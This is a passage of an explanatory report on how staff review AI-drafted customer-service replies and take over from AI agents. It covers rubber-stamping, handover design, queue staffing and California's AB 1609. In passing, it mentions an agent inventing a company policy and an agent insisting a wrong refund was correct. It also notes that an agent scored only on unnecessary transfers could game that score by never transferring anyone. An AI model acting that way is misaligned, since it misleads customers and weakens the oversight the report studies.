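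Experts who review drafts still miss many mistakes. The closest comparison to customer service comes from medicine, where doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in such drafts. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they missed factual errors about as often as omissions.

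Yet *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in trials with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Both findings can be true, because a doctor can rewrite a sentence without checking it. When T-Tech's support staff rejected a suggestion, they too had often only softened its wording. A company therefore can't take frequent editing as proof that its staff catch mistakes.

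The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing an AI-assisted labelling task were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Correcting a draft is also extra work in many support tools, where approving takes one click and editing may take a minute.

Wrong answers can be more convincing than right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an AI answer without sources or an explanation agreed with it 78% of the time when it was wrong and 67% when it was right. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a trial, so the result might apply to a customs question that a new employee couldn't answer unaided, but it wouldn't apply to a question about opening hours.

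Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much reviewers' decisions depend on what they see. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an AI agent proposed, such as sending a file. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent had built the file from the full invoice rows.

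Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the bad requests. A second group, who saw exactly what the agent would do, approved 43%. A third group also saw the user's instructions and a log of every earlier step, and approved 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, arranged to show how the earlier steps led to the request, and approved 24%. With only 20 people in each group, the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance.

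Volunteers took longer to decide with the fuller screens. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the log and 33 with the arranged version. They also refused more of the good requests, 14% with the arranged version against 8% with the short description. Those refusals would matter in a real inbox, where most drafts are right. If 30 of 1,000 drafts were wrong and reviewers behaved like the group that saw the arranged version, they would stop about 23 bad drafts and hold up about 137 good ones. Reviewers would probably refuse less often if bad drafts were that rare, but then they would also catch fewer of them.

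Staff may become less careful as they review more drafts. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the share they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell. The AI's code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, but the study did not measure its quality directly. A support manager who sees approvals rise likewise can't tell from that alone whether the drafts have improved or the reviewers have become less careful.

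### What AI suggestions do for support staff

Many companies give support staff an AI assistant that suggests replies, which staff can send, change or ignore. This is similar to draft approval. Researchers have studied it on a much larger scale, but they have mostly measured speed and customer satisfaction rather than how many mistakes staff catch.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support staff as their company introduced such an assistant. Staff with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled staff became faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the paper's finding that the top workers increasingly followed the suggestions even though this marginally lowered the quality of their conversations. Brynjolfsson,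 Li and Raymond also warn that if the best staff write fewer replies of their own, later versions of the AI will have less to learn from when new problems appear.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised test that Alibaba ran of its own assistant in early 2024. The test covered 5,940 support staff with less than a year in the job and about 2.56 million chats about orders. The assistant suggested what the problem was and how to solve it, but only at the start of a chat. On an average day, staff sent a suggestion unchanged in about 22% of their chats and edited one before sending it in 7%. Over the four weeks, they sent suggestions unchanged steadily more often, while they edited them about as often as before. This doesn't show that staff missed mistakes, since many suggestions were presumably right.

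Access to the assistant raised customers' average rating by 0.04 points out of five. About 38% of customers came back with the same problem within three days, and access to the assistant made no significant difference to that share. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant didn't give staff any new solutions to offer, because Alibaba's procedures still determined what staff were allowed to do.

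Results differed widely among staff. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth who had scored lowest before the test, but fell by 0.28 for the fifth who had scored highest. The top group's customers were also slightly more likely to return with the same problem. When the top group used the assistant, they seem to have answered more slowly and spent more time away in other customers' chats, although the evidence for the extra time away is weak. Blind trust in the drafts is an unlikely explanation for their decline, because they used the assistant in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the bottom group. Giving every employee the same drafts could therefore make a company's best staff perform worse.

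Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas ran a year-long experiment with 138 support staff and more than 250,000 conversations. Staff with AI suggestions answered 22% faster, and their messages showed more empathy and gave more information, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. New staff benefited most, and customers who wanted to cancel a subscription ended their chats in a noticeably better mood.

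The assistant did badly in two situations. Customers who complained repeatedly were hardly any happier, because their complaints were usually about problems like recurring delivery failures, which a better-worded reply can't fix. When a chatbot had already failed to help a customer, a very fast reply from an employee made the customer suspect another bot, and a longer delay improved the customer's mood. The experiment's data end in November 2021, so the suggestions came from a much older system than today's agents.

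The effect on staff was also mixed. Zhang and Narayandas found in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* that AI improved the reported mood of a meal-delivery company's chat-only staff but worsened it for those who also worked on other channels, perhaps because the other channels seemed harder by comparison.

Drafts don't always save time either. Doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing their own replies, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 clinicians at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. The software wrote a draft for every message, although 80% of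 the messages never got a reply. A support team could avoid some of this work by drafting replies only to messages that need an answer.

### Reviewing everything or only the riskiest drafts

Suppose a company has 1,000 drafts, of which 30 are wrong. If staff review them all and catch 60% of the mistakes, 12 wrong replies go out. Suppose staff instead review only the 150 drafts that the company's software rates as riskiest, which contain 20 of the mistakes. If they catch 85% of those, they miss three, and the ten mistakes in the other 850 drafts also go out. In total, 13 wrong replies go out, and staff review only 15% of the drafts.

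This result depends on staff paying closer attention when the queue is short. The table includes what happens if they don't.

| | Mistakes in the reviewed drafts | Caught | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000, catch 60% | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Review the riskiest 150, catch 85% | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Review the riskiest 150, catch 60% | 20 | 12 | 18 |

At a minute per draft and $30 an hour, the shorter queue saves $425. If reviewers' attention improves, it lets one more wrong reply through and is worth choosing unless that reply costs more than $425. If their attention stays the same, it lets six more through and is worth choosing only if each costs less than about $71.

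The 15% may also be too low, because more careful review usually takes longer per draft. Lijo uses a formula from search theory, in which the chance of finding a mistake within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. By this formula, catching 85% of mistakes takes about twice as long per draft as catching 60%. Reviewing the 150 drafts would then take about 31% of the original time. If staff spent all the original time on those 150 drafts, they would catch nearly all 20 mistakes in them, but the ten mistakes outside the queue would still be sent.

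The evidence that a short queue improves attention is indirect. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, which accompany Zhang and Narayandas's experiment, show that staff copied slightly more AI suggestions as their day went on, perhaps because they were tired. Fifty extra chats raised the share they copied by about 2.7 percentage points. But copying more suggestions doesn't necessarily mean missing more mistakes, and Alibaba's staff used suggestions less when they were handling more chats at once. A short queue also doesn't make up for a poor screen, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had only 12 decisions to make and still approved between a quarter and a half of the bad requests.

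A better reason to expect more careful review of the 150 drafts is that mistakes are more common among them. About 13% are wrong, compared with 3% of the whole queue. Psychologists have found that people miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. Reviewers' beliefs about how many drafts are wrong may also matter. In another of Lijo's tests, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When he told the AI reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When he told it that only 3% were wrong, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. People may react less strongly, but a company should still tell its reviewers why the software picked these drafts.

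### Making approval more careful

The most promising remedy is to show the source beside each claim. The screen would show the balance from the billing system next to "You owe £42.10", and the policy's text next to the double-billing promise, or a warning that the software found no such policy. The software should take these facts directly from the company's records, since the agent's summary may repeat its mistake. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that such information helps, but their volunteers took about twice as long with it. They also cite a study in which a better display helped people find errors faster but made them too confident, so the reviewer should be able to open the record itself.

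Companies can measure how carefully staff check drafts by adding a few deliberately wrong ones to the queue and counting how many they catch. The software must block these planted drafts from going out even if somebody approves them. The measurement is rough, because a reviewer who catches 18 of 30 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 42% to 75%. It may also overstate how many real mistakes staff catch, since planted errors can be easier to spot. Managers can use it to check whether the approval step works, but should be cautious about using it to rank employees.

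A limit on queue length only helps if drafts over the limit wait for a person instead of being sent unread, as Fin's can be when staff miss the time limit. Without a limit, people may stop checking what an agent does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents that work on people's files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. For code review, Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals by the same person. Support teams could easily do both.

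A second approver makes sense for public statements, but adds less protection than it seems to. Two people who each catch 60% of mistakes would together catch 84% if their misses were unrelated, but both will tend to miss the same difficult ones. Suppose half of the 30 mistakes are visible on the screen and each person catches 90% of those, while the other half need a lookup and each person catches 30%. One reviewer then catches 18, or 60%, and two catch between 22 and 23, or about 75%. The second approver would add more by checking only the facts against the records, before seeing the first approver's decision.

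Sometimes the agent can ask a person one narrow question instead of sending the whole draft. For example, an employee can answer "Did a colleague promise Priya a £10 credit on 3 May?" with a yes or no after checking the call notes. But an employee who sees only that question won't notice the hot router. The question also needs evidence beside it, because a bare request for approval is a narrow question too, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did worst on the screen that showed only such a request.

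Of these checks, only sampling after sending can find the ten mistakes among the 850 drafts nobody reviewed. But a random 100 of those replies would contain only about one mistake, so sampling, like the weekly check on delivery replies, is better for spotting topics where the agent's replies are getting worse.

### Can the reviewer say no?

Approvers need enough time to spot the drafts they should refuse. Someone who has to clear 1,000 drafts in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. At the speed of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, 1,000 decisions would take almost 11 hours with the full log and about four and a half with the short description. A company that schedules half a day for them therefore allows only enough time for review with the short description, which let more than half of the bad requests through.

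Employees also need to be realistically able to reject a draft. If rejecting one means writing a new reply, and the manager counts chats per hour, every rejection makes the employee look slower. The Air Canada case suggests that even someone who finds a mistake may be unable to correct it. Some approvers may not know the answer. Shahid and colleagues' protocol records "I should not decide this" separately from silence or a missed deadline, and an approval screen could offer the same option and pass the draft to someone who knows the answer.

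An approver without time and authority mainly takes the blame for mistakes. The company is still responsible to the customer, but products such as Zendesk's and Intercom's put the employee's name on the approved reply, so the record shows who accepted the mistake. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which a person absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

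Managers can look up the last ten drafts that staff rejected and check what the customers received instead and whether anyone corrected the source of the mistake. If staff haven't rejected any, the drafts may be excellent or staff may not be reading them, and managers can plant errors to find out. If an employee approves a wrong balance after 20 seconds, on a screen that didn't show the account, the company should change the screen and the workload before it disciplines the employee.

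## What happens after a case is handed to a person?

By the time an employee takes over a conversation, the customer has read everything the agent wrote and may be losing patience, whereas a customer never sees a bad draft that an employee rejects. The most detailed evidence on how well staff recover these conversations comes from Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, where staff watched an AI agent answer customers and stepped in when it was handling a conversation badly.

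### The Alibaba experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), describes a randomised field experiment that Alibaba ran from 15 to 31 August 2024. Taobao's customer-service staff were remote gig workers who handled about three chats at once. Software separated standard problems, which the agent could take, from all other chats. Alibaba used employee numbers to split 647 workers at random into two groups. One group of 302 supervised the agent on the standard problems and answered all other chats themselves, while the other 345 workers answered every chat themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, including a two-week baseline before the experiment, and only 5.8% of them were standard problems.

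In a standard chat, the agent worked out the problem from the order and earlier messages, asked questions, and followed Alibaba's written procedures to offer a solution. Each chat had a designated worker, who could watch it on a separate screen. Two algorithms also monitored the chat, one for signs of frustration in the customer's wording and the other for whether the request had changed into something outside the agent's range. If either found a high risk of failure, the software transferred the chat to the worker, who had to finish it. Workers could also take over without waiting for an alert.

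In the chats the agent could take, duration fell by 16.8% compared with the other group, and customers' average rating fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. About 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same problem within seven days. The agent made no clear difference to that share, though a small increase is quite possible. The estimated increase was 2.3 percentage points in the main analysis, which compared workers day by day, but this could be due to chance. In an hour-by-hour analysis, the estimated increase was 2.5 points, which is statistically significant.

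In the chats left to people, ratings rose by 0.091 points and duration fell by 1.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent took over some of the work and let staff concentrate on these chats. Workers with an agent switched away from these chats less often, but they spent only about six fewer seconds elsewhere per chat, compared with an average of 213 seconds across all chats. Because people still handled the great majority of chats, the average rating across all chats did not clearly change.

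### Results by type of takeover

Workers took over more than 65% of the agent's chats. The researchers compared the chats in each type of takeover with similar chats that people had handled from the start. They estimated changes in duration on a logarithmic scale and reported them as percentages, which is nearly right for small changes but misleading for large ones. The table gives the corrected change first and the published figure in brackets.

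| How the chat ended | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker took over after an alert that the request was beyond the agent | 44.1% | 21% longer (19.1%) | No clear change | No clear change |
| A worker took over after an alert about frustration | 8.6% | 50% longer (40.8%) | Up 6 points | Down 0.928 |
| A worker stepped in without an alert | 12.3% | 10% longer (9.5%) | Down 3.2 points, possibly by chance | Down 0.524 |
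| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter (64.6%) | No clear change | Down 0.858 |

When the request was simply beyond the agent, the worker needed more time, but the customer was as satisfied as if a person had answered throughout. Takeovers after a customer became frustrated went badly on every measure. Wang and colleagues concentrate on these takeovers, but the takeovers explain only a small part of the lower ratings. If the fall in each row is weighted by its share of the chats, about two-thirds of the total comes from chats that nobody took over. Those customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so the agent had probably solved it about as often as a person would have. The researchers suspect that customers disliked how the agent communicated. If so, better handovers would recover only a minority of the lost satisfaction, and Alibaba would also have to change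 how the agent talks.

### Does late takeover explain the failed rescues?

Wang and colleagues think workers took over chats with frustrated customers too late. Alerts about frustration tended to come late in a chat, after the customer's mood had worsened, while the other takeovers came earlier. The researchers also think workers who saw little hope of success made less effort. They compare this to learned helplessness, the passivity of people who have come to believe that nothing they do will help. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, likewise says staff know how hard it is to reverse a bad experience.

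The records show that workers did a little less after an alert about frustration. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after an alert that the request was beyond the agent. A language model rated the workers' messages as proactive in 44% of the frustration cases and 57% of the others. Empathy scores were about the same in both groups.

These differences are modest and are only weak evidence that workers gave up, because they have other possible causes. A worker who arrives late may have fewer questions to ask because the agent has already asked them. The researchers also found that workers wrote 43% of the conversation after a frustration alert, compared with 65% after the other kind. But that share would fall even if workers tried equally hard, because the agent had already said more. The averages imply that customers had roughly seven exchanges with the agent before a worker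 took over in frustration cases and about three in the others, which is good evidence that workers arrived late.

Pay may also have mattered. For chats outside the agent's range, Alibaba multiplied workers' pay by a quality bonus. It seems to have paid for the agent's chats by volume alone, whether the agent or a worker finished them, so workers would have earned nothing extra for taking longer to calm a customer. Pay can't explain why workers tried harder after one kind of alert than the other, since it was the same for both. But a company that copied Alibaba's supervision without the quality bonus might get the same poor results when workers take over.

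The comparisons by type of takeover are also less secure than the main results, because Alibaba assigned workers at random but did not randomize which customers became frustrated. The researchers matched each of the agent's chats to one that a person had handled, using twelve characteristics, including the type of problem and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. But customers who start out equally calm can differ in how easily they lose patience. The alert selected customers who had lost patience, while their matches were a mix of patient and impatient customers. Some of the 0.928-point fall may therefore reflect the customers rather than the agent or the late takeover.

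The same problem makes the result for chats the agent finished alone more convincing. Those chats went smoothly enough to set off no alert, so the comparison should have favored the agent, but ratings still fell by 0.858 points.

Customers rated only about 17% of all chats. The comparison for frustration alerts uses 446 rated chats and the one for workers who stepped in unprompted uses 418, counting both the agent's chats and their matches. Ratings fell less when workers stepped in unprompted, but with so few rated chats the difference could be due to chance. Repeat contacts are stronger evidence because the company recorded them for every chat. They rose by 6 points after frustration alerts and seem to have fallen when workers stepped in unprompted. This favours early takeover, although workers may have chosen customers they thought they could help.

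The agent was also a 2024 system that Alibaba trusted with fewer than one chat in ten. A current model could probably handle more of customers' requests, but it would take newer evidence to know whether customers would also like its manner better.

### Evidence from other companies

Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil, tested five newer agents on live customers. Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, measured satisfaction by asking customers whether they would recommend the service and subtracting the percentage of critics from the percentage of enthusiasts, which gives a score from −100 to 100. The agents scored below the bank's human experts by 1.1 points for managing cards, 6.2 for explaining products, 7.1 for credit limits, 10 for card deliveries and 23.6 for overdue debts.

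The gaps are small except on debt, the subject most likely to distress customers. This suggests that newer agents can come close to people on routine matters. But the comparison probably favors the agents, because the experts also received the cases that the agents had failed to solve. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company can raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated customers to people and leaving easy cases to the agent.

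Over several versions, the developers taught Nubank's card-delivery agent to detect frustration and offer a transfer early. They also let it order a replacement card itself, which removed the most common reason for a handover. Compared with an earlier version that could only search help articles and transfer customers, satisfaction with the agent rose by 37 points and the share of customers it served without a person rose by 29 points. The developers made other changes at the same time, so the test can't show how much the early transfers contributed.

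T-Tech's system avoids some late takeovers by passing a step to an employee whenever its confidence is low. The software then continues the case, so one employee can supervise several cases at once without watching them all. Borovkov and colleagues compared it with an older chatbot, with about 77,000 customers in each group. The system cut staff time per customer from 125 to 105 seconds, and reviewers found no significant difference in how correctly cases were resolved. This is close to Alibaba's result for requests its agent couldn't handle. Alibaba's agent left repeat contacts nearly unchanged, but customers' ratings fell, and Borovkov and colleagues didn't report ratings.

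The best test of late takeover is a debt collection study, because the company set the day of takeover in advance and the customer's mood could not affect the timing. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both AI and human callers to chase late payments. For some newly overdue debts, chosen at random, the AI called for the first five days and people took over on the sixth. People made all the calls for a similar group of debts.

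By the fifth day, the lender had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount from borrowers the AI had called. After people took over, they closed most of the gap, which shrank to 2 points by the tenth day and 0.8 by the thirtieth, then barely changed for the rest of the year. The borrowers the AI had called were also one or two points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

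Borrowers avoiding a call differ from customers seeking a refund, and the AI callers date from around 2021. The experiment also compared five days of AI calls with none, so it can't show how much an earlier takeover would have helped. But it shows that a poor start by an AI can have a lasting effect, even when people do all the later work.

### Stepping in earlier

Researchers have been trying for some years to predict when a transfer is needed. *Time to Transfer* (2020) presents a model that follows a customer's conversation with a sales chatbot and tries to predict when the chatbot will fail. The scoring method allows for small errors in timing. A company can apply the same idea with simple rules, for example by alerting a person after the agent's first failed answer instead of the third.

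The way a company scores its agent can instead discourage transfers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests of a newer version of Nubank's card-management agent, in which another language model judged whether each transfer to a person was unnecessary. This helps the company find transferred customers whom the agent could have helped. But an agent that never transferred anyone would get a perfect score on that test alone, so a company should also count the customers its agent transferred too late. Nubank measures satisfaction once a new version goes live, which should reveal some of those cases.

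Earlier alerts also cause more false alarms. Staff may take over conversations that the agent would have finished, and each unnecessary takeover makes the next customer wait longer. Earlier alerts are practical only if the company has enough staff.

### What the employee needs to know

A handover works only if the employee can continue from where the agent stopped. Priya Shah, the customer with the double charge and the hot router, shouldn't have to explain both problems again. The agent could pass on a note like this one.

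| Part of the note | Priya's case |
|---|---|
| The customer's own words | "You've charged me twice this month, and the router is getting really hot." |
| What she wants | To know what she owes |
| What the records show | The billing system gives her balance as £24.10 and lists two charges this month. |
| What the agent has said and done | It told her to unplug the router. It has not promised a refund or credit. |
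| What is still open | Why the company charged her twice, and whether other customers have reported this router |
| Why a person is needed | Possible safety fault |
| How to reach her | She is in the chat now. If she leaves, she would like a phone call. |

The handoff note should separate what the records show from what the agent said. If Cursor's agent had summarised its own conversations, the summary would probably have listed the invented login policy as a fact, and an employee might have repeated it. The note should also list any promise the agent made, because the company may have to keep it. The employee should still get the whole conversation with the note.

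Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes a similar list: the full log, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task, and an explanation of what the agent was trying to do and why it stopped. There is little evidence that such a note helps. In tests of a prototype, tasks succeeded 84% of the time with a monitor that could hand over to a person and 76% without it. But the monitor made only three handovers in 517 runs, and only one succeeded, so handovers can't explain the improvement.

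The software can write most of the note without relying on the model's recall. Gupta and colleagues describe a scratchpad that keeps the details the customer has given, the results of each lookup and the step the agent has reached. Copying these into the note is quick and avoids introducing new mistakes. The model only has to write the short explanation of what the customer wants, which the employee can check against the customer's own words.

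Companies can require some of this work before the transfer. Salesforce shows customers how to make its voice agent open a support case first, so that the caller's problem has a record even if the line drops. But a caller who reports a burn or can't find the right email address should not have to wait for this step. For urgent cases, the agent should transfer the caller first and let the software complete the record afterwards.

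### What the customer hears

The agent should tell the customer that it is transferring the case, why, and roughly how long the wait will be. It should then stop replying, because the customer could get two different answers if it continued while an employee read the notes.

The employee should begin with a name and the problem: "Hi Priya, I'm Tom. I can see two charges, and I'm checking them now. Have you unplugged the router?" This shows her that someone has read the conversation and that she is now talking to a person, which can otherwise be unclear. In a sample chat in Wang and colleagues' appendix, a customer had paid 653 and got back 598, and the AI agent insisted that the refund was correct. A worker then took over and found that the missing money was a service fee, which the customer could also reclaim. But the worker never mentioned the change and used the same "Dear" as the agent.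 Zhang and Narayandas also found that very fast replies after a failed bot make customers suspect another bot, which is a further reason to introduce the employee by name. An introduction is also better than delaying the reply on purpose, which would make someone with a hot router wait unnecessarily.

Customers dislike the possibility of being transferred. In online experiments, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked people to choose between waiting for an employee who would certainly solve the problem and starting at once with a chatbot that might fail and send them to a queue. Participants then had to spend the time their choice led to. They picked the chatbot less often than they would have if they only wanted to minimise their average wait, even when the experiment didn't mention people or bots. They disliked both the uncertainty and being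 passed on.

They might be right to hesitate. Suppose the queue for a person takes ten minutes, and the agent needs two minutes and fails four times in ten. Starting with the agent takes six minutes on average, but a customer whom the agent fails waits 12 minutes, two more than if she had asked for a person immediately. If the company then gave her a place near the front of the queue, with a wait of three minutes, she would wait only five minutes in total.

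Kagan and colleagues recommend such a faster queue, telling customers the average total wait, and being open about what the chatbot can't do. In their experiments, showing the average wait made more people choose the chatbot. Using a model fitted to the results, they estimated that their remedies could save up to 19.7% of staffing costs in a moderately busy service. However, customers who asked for a person at the start would wait longer with the faster queue. A company that uses one should watch both groups' waits, since some people avoid the agent because they can't use it easily.

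### Who takes the case, and how long it waits

The company should treat the agent's part as finished only when a named employee has accepted the case, not when it reaches a shared inbox. If nobody accepts it within a set time, the software should alert someone else. Priya's case could go to the billing or product-safety team. The safety team should take it because the router is the urgent part, and then ask billing to correct the charge, so that Priya deals with one person.

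In Alibaba's experiment, the worker was already assigned to the chat, and replies after a takeover came about 20 seconds apart on average. Most companies transfer customers to a queue, so their results could be worse. The length of that queue depends on how sensitive the escalation rules are. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, therefore recommends setting the rules and the staffing together, using a standard formula for queues:

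average wait = P / (cμ − λ)

Here λ is the number of escalated cases that arrive per hour, μ is the number each employee can finish per hour, c is the number of employees, and P is the chance that a new case has to wait. If each case takes an employee 12 minutes on average, μ is 5.

| Cases per hour | Average wait with three employees | Average wait with four employees |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 minutes | 2 minutes |
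| 14 | 53 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 15 | Grows without limit | 6 minutes |

With three employees, two more cases an hour make the average wait four times as long. A company that makes its triggers slightly more sensitive on a busy day can therefore make everyone wait longer, including the customers it most wanted to protect. Some customers also wait much longer than the average: with three employees and 12 cases an hour, about one in seven waits more than half an hour.

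The formula assumes that nobody gives up waiting. *RehearsalBench* (2026) uses a more realistic model of a call centre, in which callers hang up when the wait exceeds their patience, and some call again. Hanging up shortens the queue for everyone else, so a manager who looks only at the average wait may think the service has improved. The manager should also count the people who left and find out what they wanted, since some may have had an urgent problem, such as a fire.

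Staff may also make more mistakes under pressure. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assumes in its model that people always answer correctly, and suggests studying what happens if a growing backlog tires them. If tired staff do make more mistakes, escalating more cases could eventually make answers worse as well as slower.

When the queue gets long, the company can add staff or let the agent answer more of the cases where a mistake would do little harm. Under the earlier escalation formula, the threshold for a private order question was 27% when passing it to a person cost $5. If a long wait adds $3 to that cost, the threshold rises to 42%. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) proposes software that decides how much to automate and how to allocate staff at the same time, while learning how well each performs. Cases involving injuries, fraud or threats of self-harm should be exempt from these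 adjustments and go to the front of the queue.

Some cases can't wait in even a short queue. If the warehouse ships an order within 30 minutes, an employee who takes 53 minutes to read a cancellation request is too late. *SARC* calls the time in which someone can still undo an action its reversibility window, and proposes that the software refuse the action if nobody can review it in time. That makes sense for paying a refund to a new bank account, but refusing to lock an account lets a fraudster continue. For each kind of action, the company should decide beforehand whether refusing or going ahead would do less damage.

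### Nights and weekends

Cases that an agent escalates overnight pile up until staff start work. If two arrive each hour between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., 20 customers are waiting by morning. If 12 new cases then arrive each hour, three employees can clear only three of the old ones an hour, so the last of the 20 customers waits until mid-afternoon. Four employees would clear the backlog in two and a half hours. The company should therefore schedule more people in the morning and have them start with the most urgent cases instead of the oldest.

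When a case involves an injury or a threat of self-harm, the software should phone the person on call, because someone who is asleep won't see a message in an inbox. If that person doesn't answer, it should phone a second person. For a small shop, these might be the owner and a relative.

For everything else, the agent should give a reply time that the company can meet. "We'll reply by 11am" is better than "as soon as possible", and the software can calculate the time from the number of cases already waiting. The agent should also ask how the customer wants to hear back, since the chat window may be closed by then. A company can also give the agent less authority at night, when nobody is watching. For example, its refund limit could drop from £50 to £20 after the last employee leaves. But a deadline for returning goods should pause while a case waits for staff, so that the customer doesn't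 lose out because of when she got in touch.

### Specialists or ordinary staff

A company can give the cases its agent fails to resolve to a dedicated team, or spread them among staff who also answer ordinary cases. Alibaba spread them, and the main evidence for this approach is the higher ratings in the ordinary chats. Handling ordinary cases also keeps staff familiar with the company's products and rules, which they need to know when they take over from the agent. But workers busy with their own chats may notice a frustrated customer too late.

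Spreading the failures across many staff also gives each person little practice. In 17 days, the 302 workers took over from the agent 972 times after alerts about frustration, or about three times each. A specialist team would have handled about 57 of these cases a day. At roughly 12 minutes each, that is about 11 hours of chat, which two or three people could cover. They would quickly learn what works and have time to watch for trouble.

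But specialists would also spend every shift with unhappy customers. In a Tuck School of Business article, Lu asks "who wants that?" and suggests extra training, incentives and recognition. Wang and colleagues warn of emotional exhaustion and of specialists gradually losing touch with ordinary service. They didn't test a specialist team, so it's unknown whether one would rescue more customers. A company large enough to try it could rotate staff through the team for a week at a time, and compare repeat contacts and resignations with those of a mixed team.

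Neither arrangement will work if the company keeps its old targets. Choi and colleagues found that when the lender improved its AI callers, the AI collected 3 percentage points more in the first five days, and the people who took over on the sixth day collected 3 points less, which they attribute to the harder cases that were left. Customer-service staff will also be left with harder cases as an agent learns to answer the easy questions. Those cases will take longer, and staff ratings may fall although they are working as well as before. Managers should judge staff by comparing similar cases, and should recalculate how many people they need whenever the agent takes on a new topic.

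## What does the law require?

Most of the new laws on AI in customer service let the customer ask for a person, and some limit how long the company may make the customer wait. The laws don't require a person to check an agent's replies before they go out. Older duties apply whether a person or an AI writes the reply. A company can be liable for what its agent tells customers, as Air Canada was, and firms must report side effects and dangerous products.

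### California's AB 1609

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to private businesses with more than $500 million a year in gross national revenue (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609*, 2026), so the boots shop is far too small to be covered. The law protects people who live in California and determines residency by the address on the customer's account. It is unclear how it applies to someone who buys as a guest.

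A business of that size may not present its chatbot as human. If a reasonable person would probably be fooled, the business must also disclose clearly, in the same medium as the conversation, that the chatbot is artificial. An agent that signs its emails "Sam", as Cursor's did, would probably need such a notice, while one called "Automated assistant" might not.

During regular business hours, a business must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service. A menu choice, a typed phrase or a spoken request is enough. In the law, "customer service agent" means this person, who can be an employee or a contractor. Once a customer asks, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes or schedule a specific time within one business day for a person to contact her. Pharmacies can instead return the call within one business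 hour. After connecting her, the business must try to keep each hold to 15 minutes and total waiting to one hour.

A company can comply by offering the appointment instead of connecting the customer within 15 minutes. A customer who asks on Friday afternoon may therefore have to wait until Monday. That delay is tolerable for a billing question but too long for someone who has just given a security code to a fraudster.

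The 15-minute limit doesn't cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law doesn't mention comments under a company's Instagram posts, but a company that answers complaints there is probably providing customer service, and may have to let customers ask for a person in a comment. It is also unclear whether regular business hours can include the night. The law defines them as the hours in which the business customarily maintains "customer-service functions", which could include an agent that answers at 3 a.m. But the definition also refers to days of eight or ten hours, which suggests that legislators were thinking of staffed hours.

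The good-faith standard softens these limits. A business meets it by using commercially reasonable and practicable standards designed to achieve compliance, so one 25-minute wait doesn't prove a violation. A company would still be unwise to rely on its average wait. In the earlier example of three employees and 12 escalated cases an hour, the average wait was 13 minutes, but by the same formula about 31% of customers would wait longer than 15 minutes. A fourth employee would cut that to about 4%. A company that knew about the 31% and offered those customers no appointments would have trouble showing good faith.

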